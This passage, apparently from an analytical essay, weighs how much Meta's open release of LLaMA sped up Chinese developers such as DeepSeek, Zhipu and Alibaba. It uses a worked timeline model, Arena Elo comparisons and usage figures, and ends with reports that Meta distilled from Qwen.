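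Llama might also have helped a Chinese developer filter English web pages, as Llama 2 helped Meta. It would have been less useful for Chinese pages, and Meta's licence at the time forbade using Llama's outputs to improve other models.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company needs 10 months to prepare data and pretrain its first model. Its staff also need 6 months of fine-tuning practice, which requires a base model. They can practise on another developer's model during pretraining, but they then need 2 more months to apply what they learned to the company's model, which has a different vocabulary and different faults.

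With Llama available from the start, the staff finish practising in month 6 and pretraining ends in month 10. The transfer takes 2 more months, so the product is ready after 12 months. With no outside base, the staff can't start practising until month 10. They finish in month 16 and need no transfer because they practised on the right model. Llama therefore saves 4 months.

Now suppose that Meta never releases Llama but another suitable base appears g months after the company starts. Practice on it ends in month g + 6. The transfer can begin only when both practice and pretraining are complete, and the company can always ignore the outside model and finish in month 16. The time to a finished product, in months, is therefore:

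T = min(16, max(10, g + 6) + 2)

| When another base appears | Product ready without Llama | Months Llama would have saved |
|---|---|---|
| By month 4 | Month 12 | 0 |
| Month 6 | Month 14 | 2 |
| Month 7 | Month 15 | 3 |
| Month 8 or later, or never | Month 16 | 4 |

Llama saves no time in the first row. Practice takes 6 months and pretraining takes 10, so the staff can begin practising as late as month 4 without delaying the product. If the company had to wait longer than that for the next-best base, Llama would save it only the part of the wait beyond month 4.

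Real release dates suggest that LLaMA saved little time, if the invented durations are about right. A company that started on 3 March 2023, when LLaMA leaked, could have had ChatGLM-6B 11 days later, and LLaMA would then have saved it no time. If it needed Baichuan-13B, it would have waited a little over four months, and LLaMA would have saved it about a week.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If practice takes 9 months instead of 6, the company has only 1 month to spare, and waiting for Baichuan-13B delays it by more than three months. The time saved would also be larger if LLaMA had brought forward Baichuan-13B's own release.

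### Whether an early saving lasts

A company that saves four months on its first model by using Llama finishes each later model four months earlier than it otherwise would, but it does not develop those models any faster. Suppose the first model takes 12 months with Llama and 16 without, and each later model takes 12 months either way. The company finishes models in months 12, 24 and 36 with Llama, and in months 16, 28 and 40 without it. Someone who looked in month 36 would count three models in one case and two in the other, and might wrongly conclude that Llama had made the company 50% faster.

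A shortage of chips could erase the difference. If the company can't begin its second model until a shipment of chips arrives in month 20, it finishes that model in month 32 whether or not it used Llama for the first. US export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made capital investments of at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies, though she notes another estimate of $98 billion for China. If the supply of chips determined when Chinese companies could train their best models, a few months saved on practice in 2023 may have had no effect by 2025.

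An early lead could also grow. A company that releases a good model sooner may attract more users, engineers and investors, who help it improve the next one. Luong describes a feedback loop in China's open models, in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. Rai describes a similar cycle for Alibaba, whose Qwen models attract developers who build derivatives, which bring in more users. If such loops are strong, a four-month head start in 2023 could have grown into a much larger advantage by 2025.

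Meta's experience suggests that the benefits a developer gets from others building on its models are not strong enough to protect a lead for long. For part of 2024, developers made more derivatives from Llama than from any other model family, so Meta should have benefited most. Qwen still overtook Llama within about a year.

DeepSeek's later models are further evidence against a lasting effect, because their distinguishing methods did not come from Meta. V3 and R1 have a mixture-of-experts design that uses only 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Llama 3.1 model uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Training DeepSeek's models therefore takes about one-eleventh as much computation per token.

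Meinhardt and colleagues note that the French company Mistral had used this kind of design in its Mixtral model before DeepSeek did, but they credit DeepSeek with a particularly effective version, in which some shared networks process every token. DeepSeek also developed V3's form of attention and the reinforcement learning method behind R1.

DeepSeek may still have reached these methods sooner because it started with a design that Meta had shown to work, which could have let its engineers spend less time on the basics. But the company abandoned much of that design within six months of releasing its first general-purpose model, and it fitted its own scaling laws even for that one. Time saved early on by using Llama's design explains less of a model's quality when more of that quality comes from methods the developer worked out itself.

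### When Chinese open models overtook American ones

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people see two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of votes for A is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%.

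Lambert and Brand compared the Arena ratings of the best open models from China and the United States. China took the lead in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and its lead widened through January 2026. Arena changed its scoring in May 2025, so Lambert and Brand added 59.2 points to all earlier ratings. This adjustment can't have produced the crossover, because it was the same for both countries' models. An Artificial Analysis index that combines many tests also shows the crossover in late 2024.

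V3 was one of several successful Chinese models. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from MERICS, a German institute for research on China, notes that the presence of Chinese models on the leaderboard rose significantly between June 2024 and January 2025. By 4 December 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, 22 models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The highest of them, Zhipu's GLM-4.6, had 1442 points to gpt-oss-120b's 1368. By the formula above, users would prefer GLM-4.6 about 60% of the time, which is a clear but modest lead.

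Developers can raise a model's Arena rating by tuning it to please voters, and fluent answers can win votes without being correct. The comparison also covers only models with published weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their strongest models closed, and in December 2025 the best closed American models still scored slightly higher than the best Chinese ones. The crossover therefore shows only that Chinese developers had passed Meta and the other American companies that publish weights.

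Meta was partly responsible for the later gap. *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025) reports that Llama 4 disappointed Silicon Valley and Zuckerberg. Llama 4 came out four months after the crossover, so it can't have caused the crossover, but a stronger model might have reversed it. In October 2026 Meta claimed that Muse Spark Open rivalled leading Chinese models and sometimes beat them, The Straits Times reported, although two Chinese models still scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index.

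### Why the dates cannot settle the cause

DeepSeek-V3 came out 22 months after Meta announced LLaMA, and that timing fits several explanations equally well. A critic can say that Chinese companies studied Meta's models and overtook them in under two years. But ChatGPT had already alarmed China's technology industry in November 2022, three months before LLaMA, and Chinese labs rushed to build their own models. Meinhardt and colleagues think government support played a substantial role, and that limited access to chips pushed developers towards efficient designs.

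Measuring Llama's contribution requires knowing when a model as good as V3 would have appeared without it. Researchers usually estimate this kind of effect by comparing people who received something with similar people who did not. That is difficult here because the whole world got Llama at about the same time.

Comparing countries gives a little evidence about Llama's effect. Developers in Europe, South Korea and the Gulf could download Llama as easily as those in China, and they faced fewer political obstacles from Meta. Yet in December 2025 only one of the 25 highest-rated open models, France's Mistral Large 3, came from outside China and the United States. Access to Llama was evidently not enough to produce a leading model, so China's developers must have had other advantages. Llama may still have helped developers who already had the money, engineers and chips to use it.

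Comparing Chinese companies is more useful. Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B too soon after LLaMA to have learned much from it, but still caught up with the companies that had copied Llama's design, and was still near the top of the field almost three years later with GLM-4.6. However, one company is a very small sample, and Zhipu could also read Meta's later papers.

A proper study could test whether Chinese companies that used Llama earlier or more heavily reached a given score sooner. It would need to account for differences in their chips, budgets and staff. The most capable teams may also have needed Llama least, so heavy use could be associated with slower progress even if Llama helped everyone who used it. Work logs would be better evidence, because they would show when engineers practised on Llama and which programs and datasets from that work they reused for their own model.

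Lambert and Brand report which models led and when, but do not estimate how much any release contributed. Commey's model of withheld weights addresses delay, but applying it would require measuring the rates it uses.

### What came back to American developers

Outside developers also produced things that Meta and other American companies could use, most clearly software, and defenders of open release count this in its favour. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, people could run it with programs such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, all of which began outside Meta. Llama.cpp started as a way to run the first LLaMA on an ordinary computer. Without such programs, Meta would have had to write more of this software itself or release a model that fewer people could use.

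EleutherAI counted the wide use of Llama's conventions as a benefit to Meta, but it helped the company most while Meta's models set the standard. Programs that run Llama models now also run Qwen and DeepSeek models. Meta itself has moved away from Llama's design. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model. According to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, its closest relatives are Google's Gemma models.

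American developers have also benefited from Chinese research. Luong writes that Chinese labs made advances in architecture and training that are now industry standards, and credits R1 with popularising large mixture-of-experts designs among open models. Muse Spark Open activates about 5% of its parameters for each token, close to R1's share. That resemblance is no stronger evidence of copying than Yi-34B's resemblance to Llama, since Meta could have learned the approach from Mistral.

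It is harder to show that American developers gained useful Chinese research because Meta released Llama. The Chinese research that Meta used in Llama's own design, such as rotary embeddings, came out before Llama existed. DeepSeek's later methods count as a benefit of the release only if DeepSeek would have developed or published them later, or not at all, without Llama. A defender of Meta therefore can't argue both that Llama made no difference to DeepSeek and that DeepSeek's discoveries are a benefit of releasing Llama. If Llama did bring those discoveries forward, it both strengthened a rival and helped American developers.

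The same is true of Chinese weights. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures for open models from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In 14 months the Chinese share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7%, while Meta's fell from a peak of 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. OpenRouter reported only the ten most used models each month, so the zero means no Meta model was among them. The figures do not separate American customers from others, but Meinhardt and colleagues say adoption of Chinese models is growing in the United States too.

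American start-ups that run their products on Qwen get a good model cheaply, and Meta loses users. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1 to write much of the training data for its Llama-Nemotron models, so a Chinese company's work improved models derived from Meta's.

Chinese competition has been somewhat useful to Meta politically. Wynn-Williams told the senators that a strong Chinese model could help the company present itself as the American open option. Zuckerberg made much the same case for American open models in an August 2026 essay (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). The essay fits Wynn-Williams's suggestion, but any American company in Meta's position would say the same, and it is not evidence that Meta wanted DeepSeek to succeed.

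### Meta's use of Qwen

Meta itself seems to have trained on the outputs of a Chinese model. In December 2025, Wagner and Griffin reported in Bloomberg that a Meta team was distilling from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to help train a model code-named Avocado. They cited unnamed people familiar with the project. Meta released the model as Muse Spark in April 2026.

Quartz (2026) gave the same list of developers when Muse Spark came out and quoted a Meta spokesperson, who said the company used distillation "to learn from openly available AI models and improve our own". The spokesperson confirmed that Meta distills from other developers' open models but did not name Qwen. Quartz also took much of its article from Bloomberg, so it may not be an independent source. Meta probably used Qwen, since the original report was specific and the company's statement is consistent with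 it.

Nobody outside Meta knows how much Qwen added. The other two sources on the list were American models with published weights, and Meta could presumably have relied on those alone. By the standard applied to China's military researchers, Qwen looks like a substitute for them and may have saved Meta very little time. Whatever Muse Spark learned from Qwen may since have spread further. Nolan reports that Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, and anyone, including Alibaba, can download Muse Glimmer.

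Zuckerberg's policy proposals suit a company that learns from its competitors. He opposes restricting access to foreign open models and wants fewer American barriers to distillation. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* quotes him defending "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", which would equally protect a Chinese developer that had learned from Llama.
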